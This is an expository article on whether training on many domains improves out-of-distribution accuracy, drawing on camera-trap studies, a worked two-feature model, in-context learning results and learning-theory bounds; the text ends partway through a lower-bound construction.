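# Training on many domains and out-of-distribution accuracy: the argument and the evidence

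## Domains, out-of-distribution accuracy and two ways it degrades

Out-of-distribution generalization is a model's ability to predict accurately on data from sources that were not part of its training data. Machine-learning models are often poor at it. A classifier trained on data from one hospital, scanner or camera tends to lose accuracy on data from another, and further training can make the drop larger. One of the older proposed remedies is to keep the learning algorithm the same but collect training examples from many sources, so that a shortcut that works at only one of them does little to reduce the training error.

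### A classifier at a new camera

Camera traps are heat- or motion-triggered cameras that biologists fix in one place to record passing animals. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 photographs from twenty camera traps in the American Southwest. They trained a standard image classifier on photographs from ten of the cameras, then tested it on photographs those ten had taken on other days and on photographs from nine cameras not used in training. The region and its animals were the same in both tests. Excluding empty frames, the classifier got 19.06% of the photographs wrong at the familiar cameras and 41.04% at the new ones.

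Each camera in this experiment is a *domain*, meaning a source of data with its own distribution. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a collection of such test problems, represents each example as a triple $(x, y, d)$ of an input $x$ (the photograph), a label $y$ (the species) and a domain $d$ (the camera). The training data follow a mixture $\sum_d q_d P_d$, where $P_d$ is the distribution of domain $d$ and $q_d$ is its share of the training examples. *In-distribution (ID) accuracy* is accuracy on new examples from the training domains, here about 81%. *Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy* is accuracy on examples from other domains, here about 59%. The difference, 22 percentage points, is the *ID-OOD gap*.

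Koh and colleagues list what varies from one camera trap to another: illumination, color, camera angle, background, vegetation and how often each species appears. Because backgrounds and species frequencies both vary, a background that predicts one species at one camera may predict a different species at another. Suppose one camera faces a dry creek bed where most visitors are coyotes. At that camera the creek bed is good evidence for "coyote", and a classifier that relies on it will be right more often, even on new photographs. At another camera the visitors to the creek bed may be raccoons. The creek bed is a *domain-specific cue*, a feature whose relation to the label changes from domain to domain. The shape of a coyote's muzzle is a *core feature*, whose relation to the label is the same in every domain. In symbols, $P(y \mid \text{feature}, d)$, where $y$ is the label and $d$ is the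 domain, varies with $d$ for a domain-specific cue but not for a core feature.

The definition of a core feature is an idealization. A blurry muzzle is more likely to belong to a coyote where coyotes are common, so strictly speaking, only a feature that almost completely determines the label qualifies.

Beery and colleagues have some evidence that backgrounds matter. When they cropped each photograph to the animal, error fell to 8.14% at familiar cameras and 19.56% at new ones, narrowing the gap to about 11 points. But error was 140% higher at the new cameras than at the familiar ones, a larger proportional increase than the 115% before cropping. Cropping also makes the whole task easier and leaves lighting and camera angle unchanged, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the gap the background causes. The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so a difference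 in species mix is unlikely to explain the gap.

The problem persists in models newer than the classifiers of 2018. In *WildIng*, Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) adapted CLIP, a model pretrained on images paired with text, to African camera-trap photographs. The adapted model scored 84.77% on African data and 16.17% on American data. This drop is hard to compare with the earlier one because the species change along with the scenery.

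### Overfitting to examples and overfitting to domains

In ordinary overfitting, a model memorizes the answers to its training examples, which doesn't help it with examples outside the training set. The usual check is a validation set, a batch of examples kept out of training. If training error keeps falling while validation error rises, the model is memorizing.

Overfitting to domains is a different failure, in which the model learns a rule that works on new photographs from the training cameras but breaks down on photographs from other cameras. Shankar, Piratla and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing Across Domains via Cross-Gradient Training*, warn that conventional training will tend to "overfit on the set of domains seen during training". Their reason is that the label is typically easier to predict when the domain is known, so a flexible model can end up learning a separate easy rule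 for each training domain instead of one harder rule that covers them all.

A validation set from the training domains can reveal memorization, but not reliance on the creek bed. Let $R_d(f)$ be the error rate of model $f$ in domain $d$. Validation error estimates $\sum_d q_d R_d(f)$, an average over the training domains only. Held-out photographs from the coyote camera still show the creek bed, so the creek-bed rule works on them too. Suppose that rule is right 90% of the time at the training cameras and 55% of the time elsewhere, while a muzzle rule is right 80% of the time everywhere. Anyone choosing by validation accuracy would pick the creek-bed rule, even though it does worse at new cameras. A larger validation set does not help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the training-domain average, which does not include the error rate at the new camera.

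Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) introduced the DomainBed test suite in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They note that choosing a model using data from the training domains assumes that training and test examples follow similar distributions. They describe an alternative, leave-one-domain-out validation, in which a model is trained repeatedly with a different training domain withheld each time, and the accuracies on the withheld domains are averaged. This assumes that training and test domains both come from a single *meta-distribution*, a distribution over domains. If the next camera is unlike anything the meta-distribution would produce, this check fails too.

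Beery and colleagues used one validation set from the familiar cameras and another from a single extra camera, and in each experiment they saved two models, one for each kind of test. To guard against memorization, they also kept each burst of images whole. Camera traps take about one frame per second during a burst, so splitting a burst would put near-identical images in both the training and validation sets.

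Current practice in testing transfer to new sites is uneven. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), which presents a detector for British mammals, draws its training, validation and test photographs from one pool. It states that its scores therefore do not demonstrate transfer to a new site, and adds that such models "tend to learn the cameras as much as the animals". *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) instead evaluates its models on three public datasets that supplied none of its training images. It computes confidence intervals by resampling whole camera sites where the data identify them, because photographs from one camera are not independent, and even ten thousand from one new camera are evidence about only that camera.

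### Two meanings of "degradation"

People say that out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy "degrades" in two senses. In the first, a finished model performs worse OOD than in-distribution (ID). In the second, OOD performance falls during training while ID performance still improves or holds steady. Lin and Heckel (2023) named this second kind *distributional overfitting* in *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI*.

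A model can have a large gap between ID and OOD accuracy without its OOD accuracy falling during training. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) plotted OOD against ID accuracy for a wide range of models and found a close linear trend for many distribution shifts, which also held as training duration varied. On such a trend, the two accuracies rise together. A model might go from 80% ID and 60% OOD to 90% ID and 68% OOD. Its gap would widen from 20 to 22 points while its OOD accuracy improved throughout, so stopping training early would leave it less accurate on the new domains.

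Out-of-distribution (OOD) performance does fall in other settings. *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and tracked its performance on a shifted task. OOD performance improved abruptly at first, then declined steadily while in-distribution (ID) performance kept improving slightly.

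So evidence about one sense does not apply to the other. An experiment that compares finished models trained on five and on fifty cameras may find a smaller gap with fifty, but that does not show whether either model was better at new cameras halfway through training. Preventing the fall would not necessarily close the gap either, since a model stopped at its OOD peak can still be far more accurate on the cameras it was trained on than on new ones.

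The gap also has a weakness as a measure, because it depends on how hard the new domain is. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained a classifier to find photographs containing people, using PASCAL VOC, then a standard image collection. Its average precision (a score that rewards ranking the right images first) was 20.7 on PASCAL's own test images and 27.1 on average across five other collections, so the gap was negative. Two of the five were much easier, and the classifier scored around 50 on each. A gap can also shrink because ID accuracy has dropped, which is not an improvement. For most purposes, it is better to compare models by their OOD accuracy on the same test domains.

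### Number, diversity and quantity

Shankar and colleagues trained a recognizer of spoken commands and treated each speaker as a domain. With ordinary training, accuracy on new speakers was 62.2% with 40 training speakers, 72.6% with 100, 79.1% with 200 and 88.3% with about 1,000. But more speakers also brought more recordings, which would probably have raised accuracy anyway. Their aim was to compare training methods, and they report no run that holds the number of recordings fixed, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from having more domains.

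As a dataset expands, the number of domains, the amount of data, and *domain diversity* (how much the domains differ from one another) tend to grow together. The hypothetical training sets below show how they can vary separately.

| Training set | Cameras | Location of cameras | Photographs per camera | Total photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | one forest | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| B | 50 | one forest | 2,000 | 100,000 |
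| C | 5 | one forest | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| D | 50 | one forest | 200 | 10,000 |
| E | 50 | forest, desert, savanna and coast | 200 | 10,000 |

Suppose a classifier trained on B is more accurate at a new camera than one trained on A. B has ten times as many cameras and ten times as many photographs, and a classifier trained on C might have done just as well. Comparing A with D is safer, because both have 10,000 photographs but they differ in the number of cameras. D and E also have the same number of cameras, and differ only in how diverse those cameras are. The last two are *size-matched comparisons*. In both, the total number of training examples is equal, so it cannot explain a difference in accuracy.

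Keeping the total number of photographs fixed unavoidably means that adding cameras leaves fewer photographs per camera. Going from A to D cuts the number from 2,000 to 200, so the comparison measures the combined effect of having more cameras and fewer photographs from each. That is the relevant comparison for someone with a fixed labeling budget. A fixed camera also takes many nearly identical pictures, so 10,000 photographs from fifty cameras may hold more distinct information than 10,000 from five. Part of an apparent benefit of more domains could therefore come from having more distinct data, which the photograph count does not measure.

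Beery and colleagues began to separate these factors. In a supplementary experiment on cropped photographs, they trained on a quarter, a half and all of the images from each of their ten cameras. Accuracy at new cameras was 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4%, so adding photographs from the same cameras soon made little difference. They also plotted error against the number of training examples for one, two, three, five and ten cameras. Performance at new locations was stable beyond two cameras, contrary to what we would expect if more domains helped. They expected the gap to narrow with many more than ten cameras but did not test this.

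### Domain generalization and the claim at issue

The ordinary way to train on several domains is to pool them. *Empirical risk minimization* (ERM), which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit to the statistician Vladimir Vapnik, picks the model $f$ with the lowest average loss over the pooled examples,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

where $\ell$ measures the error on one example. The domain $d$ does not appear in the formula. ERM makes no attempt to find out which features are stable across cameras, and if pooling helps, it helps through the data alone.

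*Domain generalization* is the problem of training a model on labeled data from several domains so that it predicts well on a domain absent from training. It differs from domain adaptation, where unlabeled data from the new domain are available during training. It also differs from what Koh and colleagues call subpopulation shift, where every test domain appears in training and only the proportions change.

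Two papers from 2011 developed the idea of training on several domains. Torralba and Efros showed that a simple classifier could tell which of twelve image collections a photograph came from 39% of the time, against 8% by chance. They also found that the average precision of car classifiers fell from 53.4 on the collection they were trained on to 27.5 on others, and suggested, among other things, that dataset builders draw on multiple sources. Blanchard, Lee and Scott stated the problem formally in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*, treating each patient's blood sample as a domain and all patients as drawn from one meta-distribution.

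Early results did not favor pooling. In *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias*, Khosla, Zhou and colleagues (2012) trained car classifiers on four image collections. Classifiers trained and tested on the same collection reached an average precision of 0.743, while a single classifier trained on all four averaged 0.699 on the same tests, despite having more data. Whether a gain in OOD performance makes up for this loss of ID performance is a separate question.

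The claim examined here is that training on more domains, or more diverse ones, raises OOD accuracy and reduces distributional overfitting when the total number of training examples stays the same. The proposed reason is that cues that conflict across domains reduce the average training loss less.

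## How mixing domains weakens domain-specific cues

A two-feature model is enough to calculate how much a cue weakens when its relationship to the label varies across domains. The same model gives cases where adding domains does not help.

### A model with two features

Let the label $y$ be +1 (a coyote, say) or −1 (a raccoon), equally often at every camera. For each photograph the classifier receives two numbers:

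$$x_1 = y + \varepsilon_1, \qquad x_2 = \beta_d\, y + \varepsilon_2.$$

The core feature $x_1$ is a blurry view of the muzzle, and its noise $\varepsilon_1$ has variance 1. The cue $x_2$ is the background, and its noise has variance 0.25. The sign $\beta_d$ is +1 at cameras where the creek bed is associated with coyotes and −1 at cameras where it is associated with raccoons. Both noise terms are normal and independent of everything else. At any single camera, the cue alone gives 98% accuracy, while the core feature alone gives 84%.

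Now pool the training cameras and run ERM with squared error as the loss. It picks the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ that minimize the average of $(y - w_1x_1 - w_2x_2)^2$, and the classifier predicts the sign of $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Write $b$ for the mean of $\beta_d$ over the training data. The average of $x_1^2$ is 2, the average of $x_2^2$ is 1.25, and the average of $x_1x_2$ is $b$. The averages of $x_1y$ and $x_2y$ are 1 and $b$. Setting the derivatives of the loss to zero gives

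$$2w_1 + b\,w_2 = 1, \qquad b\,w_1 + 1.25\,w_2 = b,$$

and therefore

$$w_1 = \frac{1.25 - b^2}{2.5 - b^2}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{b}{2.5 - b^2}.$$

In a domain with sign $\beta$, the accuracy is $\Phi\!\left(\frac{w_1 + \beta w_2}{\sqrt{w_1^2 + 0.25\,w_2^2}}\right)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

With one training domain, $b = 1$ and the weights are 1/6 for the core feature and 2/3 for the cue. In-distribution accuracy is 99%, but accuracy is only 9%, far worse than guessing, in a new domain where the cue has the opposite sign.

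There is some evidence that a linear model is useful for understanding real classifiers, which are deep networks. *Domain-Adjusted Regression* (2022) took networks trained by ERM on several domain generalization benchmarks and retrained them with extra data from the test domain. Retraining only the last, linear layer usually worked about as well as retraining the whole network. This suggests that the networks had often already learned the useful features, and that much of the problem was how the last layer weighted them.

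### Adding domains when the cue's sign is random

Suppose each domain's sign is a fair coin flip. With $k$ equally large training domains, the average of $b^2$ over the possible flips is $1/k$, so $b$ is typically about $1/\sqrt{k}$ in size. In the table, $b$ has this typical size, and a new domain is "reversed" when its sign is opposite to that of $b$.

| Training domains | $b$ | ID accuracy | New domain, same sign | New domain, reversed |
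|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99% | 99% | 9% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 87% | 93% | 69% |
| 25 | 0.2 | 85% | 88% | 80% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 84% | 86% | 82% |
| core feature alone | – | 84% | 84% | 84% |

Most of the gain in accuracy comes from the first few domains. Averaged over the two kinds of new domain, accuracy is 54% with one training domain, 81% with four and 84% with a hundred. After the first few, the cue's weight shrinks slowly, halving only when the number of domains quadruples. Chance also affects the result when there are few domains. With four, there is a one-in-eight chance that the cue has the same sign in all of them, which produces the same classifier as training on a single domain.

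ID accuracy falls from 99% to 84% along the way. The pooled classifier loses a cue that works at each familiar camera, because it has only one weight for the cue and the cue's sign differs between cameras. This may partly explain why Khosla and colleagues' pooled car classifier did worse on its own training collections than classifiers trained on one collection each.

Because $b$ is a weighted mean, it depends on each domain's share of the data. Once there are enough photographs to estimate the averages, adding more from the same cameras in the same proportions doesn't change $b$. If one camera supplies half of the photographs and 99 others split the rest, the typical size of $b$ is about 0.5, the same as with four cameras that contribute equally. Fifty cameras that all face a coyote creek bed give $b = 1$, which is one reason to distinguish domain diversity from the number of domains.

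Dividing one weight by the other shows what the disagreement does:

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = \frac{b}{\mathrm{Var}(\beta_d) + 0.25}.$$

The variance of $\beta_d$ across domains adds to the cue's own noise. Pooling therefore weakens the cue by making it behave like a noisier measurement, as well as by reducing its average relation to the label.

Piratla (2023), in *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild*, states that when the training data cover enough domains, features that correlate with the label in only some of them are "naturally suppressed".

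### A cue that holds in most domains

Assuming that the cue is equally likely to point either way in each domain makes mixing look more effective than it may be. If creek beds go with coyotes at 90% of cameras, both in the training set and elsewhere, $b$ tends to $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ as domains are added, instead of to zero. The cue's weight settles at 0.43 and the core feature's at 0.33. Accuracy in a reversed domain is then about 40%, whether the training set has a hundred cameras or a million, because adding cameras only makes the estimate of 0.8 more precise. In this model, the pooled classifier does worse than guessing in reversed domains once the cue agrees in more than about 86% of domains.

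On average over new domains, the pooled classifier is right 92% of the time, while the core feature alone would be right 84% of the time. Keeping the cue is therefore better for someone who wants the best average accuracy over cameras like these. Keeping it is a failure for someone who needs the classifier to work at every camera, or who expects the next batch of cameras to contain more reversals than the last.

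Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2020), in *Efficient Domain Generalization via Common-Specific Low-Rank Decomposition*, analyze nearly the same model. Their cue strength $\beta_d$ is drawn uniformly between −1 and 2 instead of being just a sign, so it varies in size as well as direction and has a mean of 0.5. They simulated ten domains with 100 examples each and trained a linear classifier on the pooled data. The classifier's weight on the cue was 0.2 times its weight on the core feature. The formula above would give a ratio of 0.5 for a cue with this mean and variance, but their core feature is less noisy, so the cue adds less information.

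The paper also shows that using domain labels can remove much of the weight that pooled training leaves on domain-specific cues. Its method fits each domain's classifier as the sum of a common part and a domain-specific part, keeps the two parts perpendicular, and discards the domain-specific part after training. In the same simulation, this method cut the cue's weight from 0.2 to 0.03.

The effect of a leftover weight of 0.2 depends on how far the cue's strength in a new domain can fall outside the training range. With those weights, predictions would be worse than chance only if the cue's strength fell below −5, which cannot happen if new domains also come from the range −1 to 2. Piratla and colleagues want the cue's weight to be zero because they allow for test domains outside that range. Piratla's thesis gives a small example with two training domains of strength −1 and 2 and a test domain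 of strength −4. The pooled classifier separates both training domains perfectly but does poorly on the test domain.

The order in which training uses the data can also matter. In *The Implicit Bias of Heterogeneity towards Invariance*, Xu, Gu and Fang (2024) study a regression problem in which the signal is an invariant matrix plus a spurious matrix that varies by domain and does not average to zero. They prove that stochastic gradient descent (training by small steps on batches of examples) keeps the average spurious part if each batch mixes all domains. If each batch comes from a single domain and the steps are large, the spurious part oscillates and shrinks, and the method recovers the invariant matrix.

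This is a narrow exception to the arithmetic above. The proof requires the cue's variance across domains to be large compared with one plus the absolute value of its mean. For the 90% cue, the variance is 0.36 and one plus the mean is 1.8, which gives a ratio of 0.2. The ratio is 1 when the cue's sign is a coin flip, so the persistent 90% cue is harder for this method too. The theorem also applies to a matrix problem, not to image classifiers.

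### Models that can recognize the domain

A neural network can learn separate rules for different cameras, which Shankar and colleagues warn about, instead of using one weight for all of them. It can do this if each photograph also contains something that identifies its camera, such as a logo in the corner or a particular tree.

They write the ideal prediction as a sum over domains,

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_d P(y \mid x, d)\,P(d \mid x).$$

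If the photograph contains no information about which camera took it, the second factor is the same for every training camera. The opposite rules then cancel, and even the most flexible model gains nothing from a cue whose sign varies randomly between cameras. If the camera can be identified from the photograph, one term dominates, and the prediction follows that camera's rule.

In the two-feature model, a classifier that recognizes the domain reaches 99% accuracy in every training domain, while the core feature alone reaches 84%. That 15-point advantage is the same with a thousand domains as with two, so pooling no longer removes the gain in training accuracy from using the cue.

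Such a classifier has no rule for a new camera. If it applies the rule for the most similar familiar camera, and the similarity is unrelated to the sign, its accuracy averages 54%, no better than training on one domain. A classifier could instead fall back on the muzzle when it doesn't recognize the camera, but ordinary training never favors this because every training photograph comes from a familiar camera.

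*Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues, 2020) compares this to learning from two second-hand books of chess puzzles. Previous owners have marked the answers with red arrows in one book and written them in by hand in the other. A reader could solve every puzzle in both books by following the arrows and the handwriting. The paper calls this combination of shortcuts a "patchwork" solution. Only someone who had learned chess could solve the puzzles in a third book.

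They attribute part of the problem to how gradient descent combines examples. For each example, it computes the change in the weights that would reduce the error on that example, and then it averages these changes. A change that helps only with the arrows in one book and a change that helps only with the handwriting in the other can both survive the averaging.

This can happen even when the cues don't conflict. *Reappraising Domain Generalization in Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network trained on two domains of handwritten digits. In one domain each digit had its own background shade of gray, and in the other each had its own background texture. The network got 24% on plain digits, where guessing would give 10%.

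Even a linear model can combine domain-specific cues when each domain has a different one. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) gives an example with two training domains and four binary features, one of them invariant. A linear model trained on the pooled domains reached 97% accuracy on the training data and 57% in the test domain. Its weights were 2.8 on the invariant feature and 3.3 on each of two spurious features.

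If each domain in the two-feature model has its own cue that is pure noise elsewhere, a linear model's accuracy in a new domain rises from 72% with two training domains to 84% with a hundred. Each cue adds noise to the predictions in all the other domains, so the model learns to rely on it less. A network that recognizes the domain can avoid this noise by ignoring the cues that do not apply.

### Why more domains might still discourage memorizing

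The usual reply is that separate rules for each domain become harder to learn as domains are added, because the network has to tell $k$ domains apart and store $k$ rules, while the core rule stays the same size. If training favors simpler solutions, or if the network or the training time is limited, the separate rules should at some point stop being worth learning. This last step is a hypothesis. The two-feature model doesn't imply it, and no one has shown how many cameras or hospitals it would take.

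In its simplest form, the hypothesis implies that memorizing should depend on the number of examples per domain. Each additional photograph from a camera is another case where that camera's rule helps, but the rule takes no more capacity to store. Spreading a fixed number of photographs over more cameras would therefore discourage memorizing, and taking more photographs with the same cameras would encourage it.

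The most direct evidence comes from a synthetic dataset that Parascandolo and colleagues built. The core feature was a pair of interlocking spirals, one per class, which networks learn only slowly. Each domain also had a shortcut, a random vector of 32 numbers that appeared with a plus sign for one class and a minus sign for the other. The shortcuts were random in the test data. With 32 training domains, no network they trained in the standard way, with the usual methods for limiting overfitting, did significantly better than chance on the test data. Standard training first succeeded at 1,024 domains.

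The network didn't learn the spirals until it was trained on 1,024 domains. Part of this delay can be explained without assuming that the network recognizes domains, because in 32 dimensions a single linear rule can usually fit the shortcuts of up to about 64 random domains at once. Fitting more than that takes a more complicated rule, so the result suggests that the network kept fitting shortcuts well after a single linear rule stopped being enough.

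However, the comparison did not hold the size of the training set constant. Each domain added 1,280 examples, so the training set grew from about 41,000 examples to 1.3 million. The training schedule also reduced the number of passes through the data as domains were added, from 93 to 2 according to its formula. Having more examples and seeing each one less often could each have made memorizing harder.

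The same paper showed that the 32 domains already held enough information to find the spirals. A modified training method, which updated a weight only when the domains agreed on the direction of the change, reached perfect test accuracy, so adding domains is not the only remedy.

Research on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, offers a more controlled analogy. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on prompts of up to 16 input-output pairs, each prompt generated by one hidden linear rule. The number of different rules in training corresponds to the number of domains. A transformer can do well in training by working out which of the rules it has memorized from training fits the prompt. It can also do well by estimating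 the rule from the prompt's examples alone, a method that also works for new rules.

One experiment held the total number of training prompts fixed and varied the number of rules. With up to about 64 rules, the transformer behaved as if no other rules existed, and it did poorly on new ones. With more rules, it moved toward the general method. The effect of adding prompts per rule changed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 rules. Below the threshold, more prompts per rule pushed the transformer toward the stored rules, as the argument predicts. Above it, more prompts per rule made it better at new rules, which the simplest version of the argument does not predict.

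Other results are consistent with the idea that networks switch when storing many rules becomes too demanding. Larger networks, which have more room for stored rules, switched only at a higher number of rules. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made networks switch at a lower number.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, expressed this as a formula that trades off how well a strategy fits the data against how complex it is. The formula closely predicted the behavior of transformers on three kinds of task. At intermediate numbers of tasks, the transformers first generalized and then, with further training, switched to memorizing. The time before this switch grew more than proportionally with the number of tasks. On this account, diversity may greatly delay memorizing but not prevent it.

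A similar switch appears in theory for simplified transformers. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024) derives that the model moves from memorizing tasks to generalizing as task diversity rises. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that the switch persists when the training tasks have structure and does not depend on which tasks appear in the test.

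The analogy's most important weakness is that the advantage of memorizing shrinks in the regression experiments as rules are added, because a long enough list of random rules comes to resemble the full distribution of rules. For a cue with coin-flip signs, the advantage of recognizing the domain stays at 15 points however many domains are added. A switch away from memorizing in the regression experiments is therefore only modest evidence that a model would stop relying on domain-specific cues. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) gives a reason to expect patchworks to last, because once one performs well enough, the loss may create no pressure to replace it with a more unified solution.

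### What the argument requires

The argument for mixing domains depends on four conditions: cues vary across the training domains, core features are sufficient for the task, the domains are hard to tell apart or too numerous to memorize, and the test domains resemble the training domains.

Pooling domains weakens a cue only if the cue's correlation with the label varies across the training domains. If every training hospital uses the same scanner, a model can't learn from the pooled data that the scanner's image style is a poor guide elsewhere. If the correlation varies but its average isn't zero, pooling only partly weakens the cue, as in the 90% example.

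How well a classifier can do with core features alone depends on how noisy they are. If the core feature's noise has variance $v$ instead of 1, the cue's relative weight becomes $b\,v/(\mathrm{Var}(\beta_d) + 0.25)$. If the core feature had no noise, even a persistent cue would get zero weight. With $v = 9$, the core feature alone is right only 63% of the time, so a classifier that drops the cue is reliable but inaccurate. Piratla adds that the set of useful features may shrink as the number of domains grows, so a model that has to work everywhere may be less accurate than one built for a narrower range.

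*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) finds that ERM can rely on spurious features even in tasks where the invariant features fully determine the label. Parascandolo and colleagues offer one explanation: training stops once the loss is low, and if the network has learned the spurious features by then, learning the invariant ones would reduce the loss only slightly.

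When core features fall short, using many different cues weakly may limit the resulting errors. In *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) argue for this instead of trying to remove the cues. In their example, one model relies partly on backgrounds and another partly on fur. Given a dog with brown fur on grass, the first predicts "cow" and the second "camel", each with a score of 0.6 against 0.4 for "dog". Averaging the scores gives "dog" 0.4 and "cow" and "camel" 0.3 each, so the combined prediction is correct. This works only if the cues lead to different wrong answers, and the paper analyzes combining models, not pooling domains.

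A network can generalize to new domains even if it can tell its training domains apart. For example, it can recognize every camera and still classify by the muzzle. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, conclude that internal features that hide the domain are neither necessary nor sufficient for generalizing to new domains. They are not sufficient because a network may hide the differences among its training domains and still respond differently to a new one. Training on domains that are hard to tell apart removes one incentive to use the cue, but it does not guarantee good accuracy on other domains.

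Shankar and colleagues state the requirement for test domains in terms of the underlying features that make domains differ, such as slant in fonts or pitch and speaking rate in voices. The training domains have to cover the range of these features, but they don't need to include every font or speaker. Even a thousand adult voices may not cover the pitch of a child's voice. Domains can also differ in ways other than their features. For example, the argument does not cover a hospital where the disease is much rarer than at any training hospital, even if every feature looks the same in patients who have it.

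## Theorems on how many domains are needed

Ordinary learning theory is about how many examples a classifier needs before its training accuracy is a good guide to its accuracy on new examples. The theorems below are about how many domains it needs before its accuracy on the training domains is a good guide to its accuracy on new ones. Most give a rate at which error falls as domains are added, but few give a number that someone planning a dataset could use.

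### Domains as random draws

In the standard model, a meta-distribution generates domains, and each domain generates examples. The training set consists of $n$ examples from each of $E$ domains (also called environments), and the test domain is another independent draw from the meta-distribution. Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, credit this model to work by Baxter in 1997 and 2000. It suits their problem of picking out cells of one type in blood samples. The measurements differ from patient to patient, but nearly every cell type tends to score high or low on the same attributes in everyone.

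A classifier $f$ has error $R_d(f)$ in domain $d$. The quantity of interest is $L(f)$, the average of $R_d(f)$ over all the domains that the meta-distribution could produce. Its estimate is $\hat L(f)$, the average error on the $En$ training examples.

The number of domains in a training set matters separately from the number of examples. Suppose someone collects one photograph from each of 10,000 cameras. These are 10,000 independent draws from the mixture of all cameras, and a photograph from a new camera is another draw from the same mixture. Averaged over new cameras, there is therefore no out-of-distribution problem, and ordinary learning theory applies. If all 10,000 photographs come from one camera instead, the training set contains only one draw from the meta-distribution over cameras.

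### Measuring how flexible a set of classifiers is

A good score on the training data means little if the learner had so many classifiers to choose from that one was bound to fit. The theorems therefore depend on the flexibility of the *hypothesis class*, the set of classifiers the learner chooses from.

The *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "coyote if the animal is longer than $t$" have VC dimension 1. We can choose $t$ to give a single animal either label, but no $t$ makes the shorter of two animals a coyote and the longer one a raccoon. Linear classifiers with $p$ features have VC dimension $p+1$.

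*Rademacher complexity* measures how flexible a class of classifiers is on a particular set of examples. We flip a coin to give each example a sign, $+1$ or $-1$, and find the classifier in the class with the highest average product of sign and loss. The complexity is the average of this maximum over many rounds of flipping. A class with only one classifier has complexity zero, because its losses don't depend on the coin flips. A class that can produce any pattern of right and wrong answers has complexity of about one half. For linear classifiers with limited weights, the complexity typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples.

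### An upper bound with a separate charge for domains

Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, used Rademacher complexity to bound the error on new domains. Their theorem places no limit on how domains may differ: the inputs can change, and so can the relation between inputs and labels. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, every classifier $f$ in the class $\mathcal F$ satisfies

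$$L(f) \le \hat L(f) + 2\mathcal R_{En}(\mathcal F) + 2\mathcal R_{E}(\mathcal F) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2En}} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2E}}.$$

The first term is the training error. $\mathcal R_{En}$ is the complexity of the class on a sample the size of the whole training set, and the first square root accounts for the chance that the sampled examples are unrepresentative. Both have counterparts in ordinary learning theory. The other two terms account for generalizing to new domains, and neither depends on $n$. $\mathcal R_E$ is the complexity of the class on a sample whose size is the number of domains, and the last square root accounts for the chance that the sampled domains are unrepresentative.

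The table gives the square-root terms for 10,000 photographs divided among different numbers of cameras, at 90% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$).

| Cameras | Photographs per camera | Allowance for examples | Allowance for domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,000 | 0.04 | 1.82 |
| 50 | 200 | 0.04 | 0.58 |
| 500 | 20 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The datasets in this comparison are the same size, and the guarantee improves each time the number of cameras increases. With fifty cameras, the allowance for domains stays at 0.58 even if each camera supplies a million photographs.

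However, the table gives an upper bound on the error, not the error itself. With five cameras the bound is above 1, so it gives no information, because no error rate can exceed 1. The actual error might be small anyway, so a falling bound doesn't show that the error was ever high.

Li and colleagues conclude that the best classifier for new domains should be simpler than the best one for familiar domains, because their theorem penalizes a flexible class twice. They recommend ordinary ERM with stronger regularization (a penalty on complexity), tuned by holding out whole domains.

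Blanchard and colleagues derive an upper limit on error for a different kind of classifier, which takes as input both the example and the whole batch of unlabeled examples from the new domain. Such a classifier can use different rules for different domains. For instance, it could learn that creek beds go with coyotes at cameras that mostly photograph desert and with raccoons elsewhere. They prove that its error approaches the best possible for a classifier of this kind as the number of training domains, the number of examples in each and the size of the unlabeled batch grow together. If the distribution of the inputs fully determines how labels depend on them, the best classifier of this kind is as good as one made specially for the new domain. This method requires collecting a batch of data from the new domain first.

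### A limit that more data per domain cannot remove

An upper bound does not rule out a better algorithm that needs fewer domains. *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains* (Wang, Wu and Zhang) gives a lower bound that applies to every algorithm, including those that use domain labels.

In this construction, all domains share the same $m$ possible inputs, but their labels vary. A biased coin flip determines each input's label separately in each domain. The *margin* $h$ is the least bias allowed, on a scale from 0 for a fair coin to 1 for a coin that always lands the same way. With a margin of 0.1, for example, an input has its more common label in at least 55% of domains. The best single classifier predicts the more common label for every input, and a classifier's *excess error* is its average error minus that of the best one.

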